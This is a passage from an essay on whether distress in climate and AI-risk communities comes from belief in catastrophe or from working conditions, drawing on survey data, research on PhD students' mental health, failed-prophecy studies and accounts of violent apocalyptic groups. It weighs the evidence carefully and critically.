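The researchers then used a standard scale to measure specific problems, such as losing sleep or being unable to enjoy time with friends. The scholars averaged 1.94 out of 5, or roughly "almost never". Half never had trouble sleeping because of climate change, and two-thirds never had nightmares about it. Fewer than 4% said their concerns always or almost always interfered with their work. So climate change often upset these scholars but seldom stopped them from functioning, much as Greenberg found among his respondents.

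Anxiety on the scale was lower among older scholars. It averaged 1.70 among those who had studied climate change for more than ten years and 1.98 among those who had studied it for less than two. If reading grim projections steadily wore people down, anxiety should rise with experience. Sapiains and colleagues suggest that senior scholars may have learned to cope, or may feel more effective because governments invite them onto committees. Senior scholars are also more likely to have permanent posts, which would fit the view that the job causes the distress, but the study did not compare people by type of contract. The most anxious scholars may also have left before their tenth year.

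Parents were less anxious than scholars without children, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Parents were probably older on average, and people who are very worried about the climate may decide not to have children, so parenthood itself may not explain the difference.

The study had no comparison group. Scholars who were anxious about the climate also tended to be anxious in general, with a correlation of 0.47, so some of them might worry just as much in another profession. The researchers left out 70 people, including journalists, who answered the anxiety questions but did not do climate research. Even a rough comparison with them might have shown whether doing the research affects anxiety.

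Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s climate researchers reveal the emotional side of science* describes a newsroom's survey of 80 climate researchers. Of these, 31% felt emotionally affected several times a week and 41% occasionally. But the question covered the effects of either their work or changes in the climate, so someone worn out by grant applications and someone grieving over the loss of glaciers could have given the same answer. Asked about their outlook, 36% were alarmed but determined, 35% were cautiously optimistic, and 27% were either deeply pessimistic or disengaged and tired. Because the last group combines pessimism with exhaustion, the figure can't show whether one leads to the other.

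### The comparison with early-career academics

To tell whether the distress in these surveys is unusual, we need figures for people who work in similar conditions but don't expect catastrophe. Bene proposed early-career academics as a comparison group, since many of them are also young, ambitious and uncertain of their next job, and used GPT to find figures for them. Many looked similar to Greenberg's.

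Some of these figures are not really comparable. In a 2019 *Nature* survey, for instance, 78% of doctoral students put work-life balance among their top five concerns. That doesn't show how many had trouble switching off, because even a mild concern can make someone's top five.

Four figures are more useful and match their original sources. Two come from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which combined earlier studies of PhD students. The third comes from *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022), which measured loneliness among doctoral researchers in Berlin. The fourth comes from *Nature*'s 2020 survey of postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD.

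| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics | Academics surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 54% (anxiety or worry) | 17% (clinically significant symptoms) | 15,626 PhD students in nine studies |
| Depression | 29% (hopelessness or depression) | 24% (clinically significant symptoms) | 23,469 PhD students in 16 studies |
| Loneliness | 32% (loneliness or isolation) | 24% (severe or very severe) | 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin |
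| Thoughts of leaving | 45% (cutting back or leaving) | 51% (leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns) | About 7,600 postdocs |

Even these pairs of figures measure different things. Anyone who worries about work could choose "anxiety" from Greenberg's list, but PhD students counted as anxious only if they scored above a threshold on a symptom questionnaire, so the first row doesn't show that people in Greenberg's survey are three times as anxious as PhD students. In the last row, the academics faced the stricter question, since Greenberg's respondents counted if they had merely thought about cutting back.

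The surveys were also taken at different times. The Berlin researchers answered in January and February 2021, during a strict lockdown, and 76% of them said the pandemic had worsened their mental wellbeing. The postdocs also answered during the pandemic. Greenberg's sample is also small. With 80 answers, chance alone could easily move a figure of 45% by about eleven points in either direction, more than the gap between his respondents and the postdocs.

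Estimates for PhD students also depend heavily on how researchers measure distress. *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* reports that 57% of 1,225 American doctoral students scored above the cutoff for moderate-to-severe depression. Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues (2024), in *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared*, used Swedish medical records and found that 6.7% of PhD students received a diagnosis or medication for depression in a given year. They estimated that a screening questionnaire would have put the rate at about 10%. People in AI safety could look quite healthy or unusually depressed, depending on which of these figures we compare them with.

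The Swedish records give better evidence about what causes distress. Keloharju and colleagues followed 3,407 PhD students from four years before they started to four years after, and compared them with people who stopped after a master's degree. The two groups had similar mental health trends before the PhDs began. Afterwards, the share treated for depression was 1.1 percentage points higher among the PhD students than among their peers. The whole gap arose during the programme, so it can't be explained by depressed people choosing to do PhDs.

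Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of PhD studies on mental health*, found a similar pattern in prescriptions for psychiatric medicine. Before their PhDs, students used these medicines about as often as similar people with master's degrees. Their use had risen 40% by the fifth year and fell after that, when most had graduated. The rise occurred in most disciplines, with medicine and health sciences the main exception.

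Probably few of these students were studying catastrophe, so their experience is good evidence that a research job can harm people's mental health without a belief in catastrophe. Such a belief might still add to the harm. The harm was also fairly small, with about one extra student in ninety treated for depression each year.

Distress is common among young researchers. *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisörner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) combined 228 samples totalling 138,446 people. Of these, 29.9% reported elevated psychological distress, according to *Science Cannot Afford to Lose a Generation*. Optics & Photonics News' *A Mental Health Crisis in Academia* notes that this is more than in the general population. Most people in AI safety are young and many are researchers, so a survey showing that many of them are unhappy does not, on its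 own, call for a special explanation.

### Short fellowships and insecure careers

Another forum member objected that academia has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those problems, something else must be the cause, and the belief is the obvious candidate. This argument would be strong if AI safety jobs were secure, but Bene replied with evidence that many are not.

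AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025, by one estimate. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, and about 300 on other fellowships. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a post may last for years and a fellowship for ten weeks, but they suggest that temporary work is a normal part of the field.

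MATS, a well-known fellowship for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of its applicants around 2024 and has since accepted between 4% and 7%. About three-quarters of its fellows now continue into an extension of six to twelve months, which in 2024 required winning an outside grant. MATS followed up one group of 18 fellows five months after their extension. Six of them were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

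Eighteen people are far too few to give a reliable unemployment rate. A larger dataset covers 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, and about a fifth of them had done another such fellowship at some point. MATS reports that some 80% of its former fellows are still in AI safety, but Bene points out that many of them may be moving between temporary positions.

A fellow might move to Berkeley in June, apply for an extension in August and still not know in November whether she will have an income in the spring. She reads about human extinction during the day and spends her evenings with people who are applying for the same few jobs. If she sleeps badly, she may not be able to tell whether fear of extinction or worry about work is keeping her awake.

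Some people in AI safety have secure and very well-paid jobs, particularly at the large AI companies. If job insecurity were the main cause of distress, they should be much less distressed than the fellows. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two groups, and Bene could find no census of how many people in the field have stable jobs.

### What burns activists out

Volunteers are useful to study because they have no paid position to lose. In 2019 Paul Gorski, Stacy Lopresti-Goodman and Dallas Rising published interviews with 17 American animal rights activists who had burned out. Some felt overwhelmed by how much animals suffer, as we would expect if the cause itself were distressing. But they also blamed other activists for attacking or belittling them, and a movement culture that made it hard to admit being tired. In earlier interviews by Gorski and Cher Weixia Chen, social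 justice and human rights activists had similarly described infighting and pressure to act like martyrs.

The sociologist Kathleen Rodgers found that paid staff at Amnesty International felt guilty about looking after themselves, because their own troubles seemed trivial beside those of people in prison or under torture. Their beliefs about other people's suffering had become an unwritten rule about how to behave at work.

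After two people who worked for Amnesty killed themselves in 2018, the organisation commissioned an outside review of staff wellbeing. In the reviewers' survey, 39% of staff said they had developed mental or physical health problems as a direct result of working there. The reviewers recognised that reading about atrocities every day is hard, but they attributed most of the problems to the organisation's culture and poor management, including bullying.

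This is some of the best evidence that the job causes the distress, because Amnesty's staff deal with subjects as distressing as any in climate science. But it relies on people's own accounts of what distressed them. An activist who left after a row will remember the row, and she may find it easier to blame a colleague than to say she couldn't bear the subject any longer. Interviews with people who have burned out also can't show that they faced more infighting than people who are still active.

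Climate professionals often attribute their distress instead to the feeling that their work has no effect. *Raising alarm bells for a struggling sector* (Steentjes and Roberts, 2024) cites a 2023 American report in which burned-out professionals named feeling unable to solve the climate crisis as a primary reason, and also said they felt lonely and isolated. A scientist might tolerate a forecast of 3°C and a sixty-hour week, but not writing a fifth report for ministers who ignored the first four. Better working hours wouldn't solve her problem, and a milder forecast might not either.

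Steentjes and Roberts also emphasise guilt, though they acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied it in climate professionals. Someone who can calculate the emissions from a flight may feel bad about the holiday that was supposed to restore her. They also blame institutions, citing a British study in which, by their account, two-thirds of participating climate academics were thinking of leaving because they felt their universities or senior colleagues did not support them.

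### Who is missing from the surveys

People who are struggling may be more willing than others to answer a survey about struggling. Suppose 1,000 people receive the link and 300 of them are burned out. If one in five of the burned-out people replies, but only one in twenty of the others, 60 of the 95 replies (63%) will come from burned-out people, even though the true rate is 30%.

Distress may also come first, helping to produce the belief and so influencing which field people choose. Someone who has always been anxious may find the case for human extinction more convincing than a cheerful person does, and depression can make any future look worse. Studies of PhD students have found little sign of a similar effect. Berry reported in a presentation that earlier mental health problems did not explain the gap between doctoral researchers in Britain and a comparison group, which is consistent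 with the Swedish records. But people don't usually start a PhD because they are frightened, so these findings are only weak evidence against such an effect in AI safety.

A badly chosen comparison group can make distress look far more unusual than it is. *The challenges and mental health issues of academic trainees* discusses a study in which 39% of graduate students had symptoms of anxiety, against 6% of the general population. Critics pointed out that the 6% came from a German sample rather than an American one. A better study in the same review compared PhD students in Flanders with three other groups of highly educated people, and the PhD students still had 1.5 to 4 times the risk for each of twelve symptoms. A fair comparison group for people in AI safety would be machine-learning researchers of the same age who don't expect a catastrophe.

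Finally, surveys of a profession miss people who have already left it. Suppose 100 people join a climate institute, 40 become so distressed that they leave within three years, and 12 of the remaining 60 are distressed. In a survey in the fourth year, 20% of staff will report distress, although the work has distressed 52 of the original 100. Missing the people who left makes the work look less harmful than it is, while anxious people's greater willingness to answer surveys makes it look more harmful. Nobody knows how large either error is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

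### Separating belief from working conditions

Researchers could already use Sweden's medical records to test the effect of studying climate change. Keloharju and colleagues inferred each PhD student's broad field from where the student worked. Researchers could try to identify climate institutes in the same way and compare their PhD students with physicists and geologists on similar contracts. If prescriptions rose equally in both groups, studying climate change would probably not be adding much harm.

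AI safety fellowships offer another way to separate the effect of the belief from that of the job. A programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants must turn away many who are almost as good as those it accepts. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff probably have similar beliefs about AI, but only those above it get the fellowship. If the fellows were more distressed two years later than those who narrowly missed out, it would be reasonable to blame the fellowship and the career it led to. Researchers would have to wait that long because rejection is upsetting too, and could hide the difference in an earlier comparison.

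To measure the effect of the belief, researchers would need to keep the job the same. Large AI companies employ many engineers on similar pay and contracts, some of whom think AI may kill everyone while others consider this absurd. Researchers could survey both groups every few months about their hours, sleep, exhaustion and estimate of the risk, and keep surveying those who resigned. They could then check whether people who became more alarmed, for example after an unexpected advance in AI, then slept worse while their working conditions stayed the same.

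Comparing only people who work equally long would help separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the hours, but it would hide part of the belief's harm if the belief makes people work longer. The researchers should therefore report the difference in distress both with and without an adjustment for hours.

A funder could test the effect of job security by holding a lottery among the people it has decided to support, giving some three years of funding and the others one year with the chance to renew. Both groups would start with the same beliefs on average, so any later difference in distress would come from the length of the grant. The lottery might also show that fear of catastrophe and job insecurity make each other worse. Losing a post may be much harder on someone who thinks she is also losing her chance to help prevent extinction than on someone who only needs the salary. If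 so, longer grants should reduce distress most among the people who are most afraid.

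## What happens when predicted dates pass

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, became famous for its claim that committed believers who have one another's support will keep their belief after a predicted catastrophe fails to occur, and will recruit harder than before. If the claim is right, a community could last for decades while holding a mistaken belief.

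### Dorothy Martin's flood

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that beings from space were sending her messages by moving her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at a Michigan university's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Festinger and his colleagues learned of the prediction from a newspaper. They and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe, and waited with its members for the saucers.

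In their account, the group had sought a little publicity in late summer and then mostly avoided reporters. Members prepared for the journey by practising a password and removing all the metal from their clothes, but no saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then contacted the newspapers they had been turning away, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols and hoped that the saucers were only late.

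Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. A man who has lost his job because he believed a flood was coming can't easily accept that there was never going to be one. New converts ease the discomfort, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) lists five conditions that must hold for the theory to apply. Members must believe deeply, have done things that are hard to undo, and have the company of other believers. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and it must plainly have failed.

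### What the researchers' notes show

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with the researchers' notes, some of them from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. The notes contradict the book about when the recruiting happened. Martin's messages had been telling her since April to find followers. In September, a magazine had printed Laughead's announcement of the prophecy and his plans for a book of Martin's teachings. On 18 December, three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote that newspaper stories had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

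*When Prophecy Fails* also interprets similar events differently. In early December a salesman came to offer Martin a cemetery plot, and she and another member spent more than an hour explaining the prediction to him. On 18 December, after the saucers had first failed to arrive as expected, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book uses the salesman's visit to show how little the group was recruiting and the sergeant's to show how hard it was trying to recruit.

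Through Riecken, the researchers helped to produce the reaction they reported. Martin took him for someone of great spiritual importance and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers did not arrive, he mocked her first explanation and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger's notes record that Martin brightened and started writing. She wrote the message about the light.

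The group soon broke up. An observer who visited on Christmas Day found no leader and no sign of recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a flying-saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught under the name Sister Thedra. Her followers from that period compiled 24 volumes, which contain no defense of the prediction.

Kelly makes a strong case that the recruiting came first and that Riecken interfered. He has less evidence that the authors knew their main claims were false, since researchers can interfere in a study and still believe their theory. He may also exaggerate how completely members stopped believing. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like reinterpreting the prophecy than abandoning it. Laughead, his wife and Martin went on studying messages from space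 together in Latin America.

Kelly answers that only belief in Martin's particular flood should count. That is a fair test of the book, which didn't predict that members of failed Christian sects would give up Christianity. But the three people who had given most to the group carried on with much the same work after it ended, and that also matters to the question of what keeps people going.

Psychologists have tested the theory of cognitive dissonance in many experiments, including Aronson and Mills's study of embarrassing initiations, so it doesn't depend on Martin's case. In another common experiment, students write an essay against their own opinion. Those who feel free to refuse should experience more dissonance, and so change their opinion more, than those who have little choice (Sleegers et al., 2024, *When Replication Fails*).

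*A Multilab Replication of the Induced Compliance Paradigm* (2024) repeated this experiment in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 people and found that having a choice about writing the essay made no significant difference. But students who argued for higher tuition fees did shift their opinion more than students who wrote about something neutral. Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that this second result tends to support the core of cognitive dissonance theory. It might also mean only that people persuade themselves when they have to think up arguments. The theory therefore has other support, but it is shakier than textbooks once suggested.

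### Whether groups usually survive

Stone observes in *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) that scholars have reduced *When Prophecy Fails* to its claim about recruiting. Few later studies found that recruiting increased, and several found that it fell. The claim that groups survive has found much more support, largely because of two influential reviews.

Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued that outsiders notice only the predicted date, while members also have rituals, friends and a broader picture of the universe. When the prediction fails, they meet to comfort one another and reinterpret the prophecy as having come true invisibly. In the early 1960s, for example, about 135 members of an American Pentecostal church spent 42 days in fallout shelters waiting for a nuclear war. When they came out, their leader asked whether they had won a victory, and they shouted that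 they had. They reread their prophecies, decided that none had predicted an imminent attack, and concluded that God had been testing them. In 1999 the sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed more cases and agreed that many groups survive, though he warned against relying too much on Martin's.

Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) argues that both reviews are wrong and that groups most often dissolve. Kelly reports that of five groups Melton cited as survivors, two dissolved immediately, one lost many members, and the fate of another cannot be checked. Dawson listed a Canadian group as a survivor although, according to his own source, it no longer existed.

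Kelly also thinks the record is skewed by survivorship bias. A group that lasts publishes books, buys a building and answers letters from sociologists, while one that collapses within two weeks may leave only a line in a local newspaper. If 100 groups predicted the end of the world and 30 survived, but scholars heard about 27 of the survivors and only 7 of the 70 that collapsed, the survival rate would appear to be about 79% instead of 30%.

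| | All groups | Groups scholars hear about |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | 30 | 27 |
| Died | 70 | 7 |
| Share that survived | 30% | 79% |

Suppose fewer than one in three groups survived a failed prediction, but survivors were better known, so about four in five of the 34 known cases survived. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Even a scholar who studied all 34 cases carefully would then overestimate the survival rate. The same error may distort much of what people believe about persistence, since Jonah House is still famous and a resistance community that closed after eighteen months is not.

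Kelly's conclusion that a failed prophecy is fatal to a group also requires evidence that groups with failed dates break up sooner than similar groups without them. Local flying-saucer clubs often lasted only a few months even when nobody had set a date, and most communes broke up quickly.

Studies that begin before anyone knows what a group will do avoid most of the bias. Of three groups studied this way, Martin's dissolved, the Pentecostals held together for at least the first weeks, and the third, which researchers joined before its predicted date, lasted for many years while its members lost interest in dates.

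### A sect with twenty failed dates

That third group was a small Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana. Its founder, Leland Jensen, was a chiropractor who had received his revelation in prison while serving a sentence for molesting a teenage patient. Balch and colleagues spent the night of 29 April 1980 in the sect's fallout shelters, waiting for a nuclear war that Jensen had predicted to the minute. They or their colleagues returned several times over the next sixteen years, during which Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, set more dates, bringing the total to twenty by 1995.

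The two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have predicted, but their followers did not. The leaders issued press releases after each failure, and Chase once claimed a perfect record. At the first meeting after the 1980 date, Jensen shouted at his followers to teach as never before and brought a large box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took any. Attendance fell sharply. The groups in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded, but nobody in Missoula left for six months. Those who eventually left usually blamed arguments over doctrine or quarrels with other members.

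Before the second date, in 1986, members told one another that the prediction might be a test or that Jensen was only human. They made few preparations, held a potluck supper the night before, and went to work the next morning. By the 1990s most of them ignored the dates. A former official of the sect said that members had become immune to them and would be shocked if a prediction came true. They now spent their time on a choir, a television show and a governing council that argued about procedure.

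Members of this sect stayed for the friendships and routines that hold other communities together, but the purpose they had joined for gradually stopped affecting what they did. A campaign that announces a new last chance every two years could likewise keep loyal members who no longer act as though the danger were real.

### The Millerites and the Jehovah's Witnesses

William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return between March 1843 and March 1844. When that period ended, one of his followers recalculated the date as 22 October 1844, according to the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Days of Disappointment*. Miller had perhaps 50,000 followers. When that day also passed, he admitted his error, but according to Melton most of his followers were not ready to give up.

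Hiram Edson and a small group had waited in his barn until midnight. In the morning they prayed and set out to comfort other believers. On the way, Edson decided that they had the right date but the wrong event. He concluded that Christ had entered the inner room of the heavenly sanctuary that day to begin a new task, rather than leaving the sanctuary to come to earth, a claim nobody on earth could check. The people who accepted it became the Seventh-day Adventists, who had about 3,500 members when they organised in 1863 and have more than 20 million today. *When Prophecy Fails* was therefore wrong to say that the movement had virtually disappeared by 1845. But most of those 50,000 people seem to have ended up elsewhere, and the church grew by attracting people who had never waited for October 1844.

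*America's Advents* (Ryrie, 2017) says that the Jehovah's Witnesses also emerged from the collapse of Miller's movement. They faced a similar test in 1975, when, by their chronology, 6,000 years had passed since the creation of Adam. Their publications said little about what would follow, but convention speakers encouraged members to expect something momentous, and some members sold their homes to spend the remaining time preaching. The number of active Witnesses fell by a few per cent in the late 1970s and had recovered by about 1980, when the leadership expressed regret for raising expectations. Kelly cites a study of Dutch Witnesses which found that the failed expectations harmed their recruiting.

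The Witnesses lost far less than the Millerites, probably because they had staked less on the date. Miller's followers had talked about little else for two years, and many had quarrelled with their churches over it. The Witnesses had a publishing house, weekly meetings and many other doctrines, and their leaders had never fully committed to the date in print.

Both movements took their dates from the Bible, and Kelly argues that groups with a widely accepted authority do better than groups that rely on one person's revelations or psychic powers. This may be because their members can blame a failed date on a smaller mistake. A preacher's followers can decide that he added up the reigns of the kings of Judah wrongly, keep their faith in the Bible, and let someone else redo the sum. But if Martin says a space being has promised a saucer at midnight, and none comes, her followers have to wonder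 whether she has ever received a message from space.

Groups that rely on a prophet's visions sometimes survive a failed prediction too. Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who relied on her own visions, announced at 64 that she would give birth to a divine child. She died in 1814 without giving birth, and most of her followers stayed after one of them said the child had gone straight to heaven. Size may also help explain why groups that rely on the Bible survive. They tend to be bigger, and a movement of 50,000 can lose nine-tenths of its members and still exist, while a group of thirty probably can't.

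### Dated predictions and standing risks

Scientists and campaigners who forecast from evidence also have an accepted authority, since one bad forecast doesn't discredit physics. Some of their dated predictions have failed too. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was certain that, if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. In November 2016 Guy McPherson, a retired American ecologist, said on New Zealand television that he couldn't imagine a human being left on earth in ten years. Most climate scientists thought this was nonsense at the time, and the ten years ended last month.

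Most people in these communities don't expect catastrophe on a particular date, but believe it could happen in any year. Even the Doomsday Clock, which looks like a countdown, doesn't give a date. One year without a catastrophe doesn't refute this belief, though enough such years should lower the estimate of the risk. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. At 5% a year, it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. The decades since 1945 are therefore strong evidence against a 5% annual risk, but hardly any evidence against a 1% risk.

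This is reasonable, but it could also protect a mistaken belief for a very long time. A campaigner who says the risk is 1% a year will probably not live to see good evidence that it is really 0.1%. She can still check her reasoning, for example by counting false alarms and near misses, or by noticing whether her estimate ever goes down. Someone who raises her estimate after every crisis but never lowers it after a treaty has begun to resemble Jensen and Chase, who found confirmation in whatever happened.

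### Climate deadlines and the 1.5°C goal

Climate campaigners have set many deadlines. In 2008 the British writer Andrew Simms and his colleagues announced that after 100 months the world would probably lose its chance to avoid dangerous warming. He counted down the months in a newspaper column until the end of 2016, then carried on campaigning. In 2018 Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025. Britain missed the target by a wide margin, and the group still exists.

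Neither case is really a failed prophecy. A demand can't turn out false, and a deadline like Simms's marks the end of an opportunity, which nobody sees happen. The 1.5°C goal is similar, because when the world approaches that level of warming, climate scientists' warnings have come true even though they failed to persuade governments. Climate campaigners therefore have to explain why anyone should keep working after the predicted harm has begun, a different problem from the one Martin's followers faced when no flood came.

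The goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C has no single day when it fails. The year 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, but scientists usually judge the goal by an average over about twenty years. In October 2025 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the world would inevitably pass 1.5°C. He asked governments to keep the overshoot small and short, and to bring temperatures back down later. Governments meeting in Brazil the following month adopted similar language. Many scientists and campaigners had already begun to say that every tenth of a degree matters.

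Talk of returning to 1.5°C is partly a reinterpretation, since the same people once spoke of it as a limit. A plan to cool the planet late in the century is also convenient for politicians who will have retired by then. But people will be able to measure whether temperatures fall, whereas nobody could inspect Edson's heavenly sanctuary. The claim that each tenth of a degree does harm predates the overshoot and rests on separate evidence.

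The greater danger is probably the one seen in Missoula. In 2019 Shinichiro Asayama, Mike Hulme and three other researchers warned that climate deadlines could make people either panic or stop listening once a deadline passed without visible disaster. They had little direct evidence about committed campaigners. The *Guardian*'s survey of IPCC authors shows that people can believe the 1.5°C target is lost and keep working, but nobody surveyed those who had already left.

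### AI timelines

Forecasts about AI are closer to prophecy in form, because many of them have dates. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems surpass the best human programmers early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, they kill nearly everyone by about 2030. The authors presented it as a plausible course of events rather than a firm prediction, and when it came out, Kokotajlo's best guess was already about a year later than the scenario's timeline.

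At the end of 2025, the group published a new model that predicted programming would be fully automated in the early 2030s. The *Guardian* reported in a headline that a leading expert had pushed back the date by which AI might destroy humanity. The group also graded its scenario and found that progress in 2025 had been about two-thirds as fast as the scenario described. In spring 2026, after AI improved faster than the new model implied, the group moved its dates earlier.

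Unlike the prophets, the forecasters gave probabilities, published their method, graded their own predictions and moved their dates both earlier and later. Miller's followers and Jensen's deputy only moved theirs later. Honest forecasters should revise their forecasts, but someone who revises often enough can avoid ever being clearly wrong. Readers can guard against this by scoring the original forecast as well as the latest one.

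*AI 2027* overestimated early progress, which was unusual because AI has mostly advanced faster than forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records put the chance at 2.3% and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were wrong by a much wider margin about famous open problems in mathematics.

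People who fear AI have not had to explain why the technology failed to arrive. Many of them expected it sooner than their critics did, and have good reason to feel vindicated about that. But the catastrophe they fear has not happened so far, and a correct forecast of what AI can do is only weak evidence about whether it will kill anyone.

Researchers who fear that AI will escape human control can reasonably answer that they are worried about machines well beyond today's. But that threshold can move every year, as the predicted date of Armageddon did in Missoula. A researcher could write down now what capabilities an AI would need before she expected it to escape human control, and how long after that she would wait before deciding she had been wrong. Setting these criteria fairly would be much harder after she had spent another ten years in the field.

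Yudkowsky has put at least one date in writing. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Those terms suggest roughly even odds, though Yudkowsky half-joked that he made the bet because Caplan always wins his bets. If Caplan wins this one, the result should considerably change the views on AI of someone who had put the chance of catastrophe by that date at 90%, but hardly affect those of someone who had put it at 5%.

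## When close groups become abusive or violent

Some groups that expected the end of the world have abused their members or killed people, and critics of the existential risk community think that this community could do the same. But a predicted date may fail without doing much harm. In Missoula, members of Jensen's sect ended up with a choir and a television show.

They argue that what keeps people at this work can also corrupt it. Members believe everyone may die soon, and that belief can be used to excuse almost anything. They also believe they understand a danger most people have missed, which gives them a reason to ignore outsiders. Many of them live with, work with and date one another. These ties stop tired researchers from quitting, but they may also stop mistreated ones from leaving, and objecting can put a member's home, job or relationship at risk.

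### AI risk as apocalyptic religion

The best-known comparison with religion is in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. He found the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular works by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. These writers felt trapped in a flawed world and in mortal bodies. They expected a perfect world to replace this one soon, and thought people would enter it by moving their minds into machines. Geraci also thought this story helped roboticists win prestige and research money.

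The writers Geraci studied were mostly optimists. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Beth Singler described despair as well as hope among transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their present limits, and among groups that discuss superintelligence. She has also written about "Roko's basilisk", the idea, posted by a LessWrong user in 2010, that a future superintelligence might punish people who had imagined it but hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, and some readers said the idea had distressed them. Singler compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case he exists.

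People who fear AI reply that a belief can resemble religion and still be true. Nuclear missiles resemble the fire that falls from heaven in the Book of Revelation, and they are real. Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2007 that flying-saucer cults would probably exist whether or not there were aliens, so their existence is no evidence against aliens.

This reply is correct, and neither Geraci's comparison nor Singler's shows that AI is safe. But if people are drawn to stories in which a few people foresee the end, they may accept weak arguments for one, so they have reason to check the arguments carefully. The resemblance is also a reason to ask how earlier apocalyptic groups behaved.

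### What makes apocalyptic groups violent

Most communities that expected catastrophe were peaceful. In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), the historian of religion Catherine Wessinger compared several that were involved in violence and concluded that expecting a catastrophe doesn't make a group violent by itself. Some groups suffered violence mainly because outsiders attacked them. She put the Branch Davidians, a Christian sect near Waco, Texas, in this category. In 1993 federal agents raided their home to search for illegal weapons, and four agents and six members died. After a 51-day siege, another 76 people died when the building burned down. Other groups, which she called revolutionary, set out to overthrow a government or a social order.

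Wessinger called a third category "fragile". Members of a fragile group turn to violence when internal problems and outside opposition threaten a goal they consider more important than their lives, and they use violence to save it. Her main example was Jonestown. By 1978 Jim Jones was ill and using drugs heavily, the settlement couldn't support itself, and former members and relatives were campaigning against him. In November Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate, and more than a dozen residents chose to leave with him. Gunmen from the settlement killed Ryan and four other people at a nearby airstrip. More than 900 people, about a third of them children, then died at Jonestown, most from cyanide.

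John R. Hall, the sociologist who reanalysed Kanter's data on communes, put more emphasis on the conflict between a group and its opponents. In *Apocalypse Observed* (2000), he and two colleagues described how each side's actions can confirm the other's fears. Relatives and former members warn that a group is dangerous, journalists and officials start to investigate, and the leader tells his followers that the persecution he predicted has begun. Hall thought that warnings of another Jonestown helped bring about the raid at Waco.

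Officials sometimes overreact. *The Demise of Religion* (Stausberg, Wright and Cusack, 2020) notes that even democracies such as the United States, France and Germany have raided small religious groups that were seen or misrepresented as threatening.

Between them, Wessinger and Hall identify four warning signs: isolation, a leader whose position is under threat, pressure from outside and a mission that is failing. These signs are more useful for explaining past violence than for predicting it. They mostly studied groups already known for violence, and many peaceful groups must have been isolated or had a struggling leader. Heaven's Gate was under little outside pressure when 39 of its members killed themselves in California in 1997. The Plowshares communities have faced police, prison and failure for decades without attacking anyone.

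A failing mission is probably the most relevant sign for people who fear AI. Companies release stronger models every few months, and someone who thinks one of the next few could kill everyone may see each release as a defeat.

### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

The existential risk community overlaps heavily with the rationalists, the people who gathered around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think. The fullest account of abusive rationalist groups is Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, some of them Brennan's friends or former partners. These ties got Brennan unusually frank answers, but the essay is an insider's view based on a small and personal sample.

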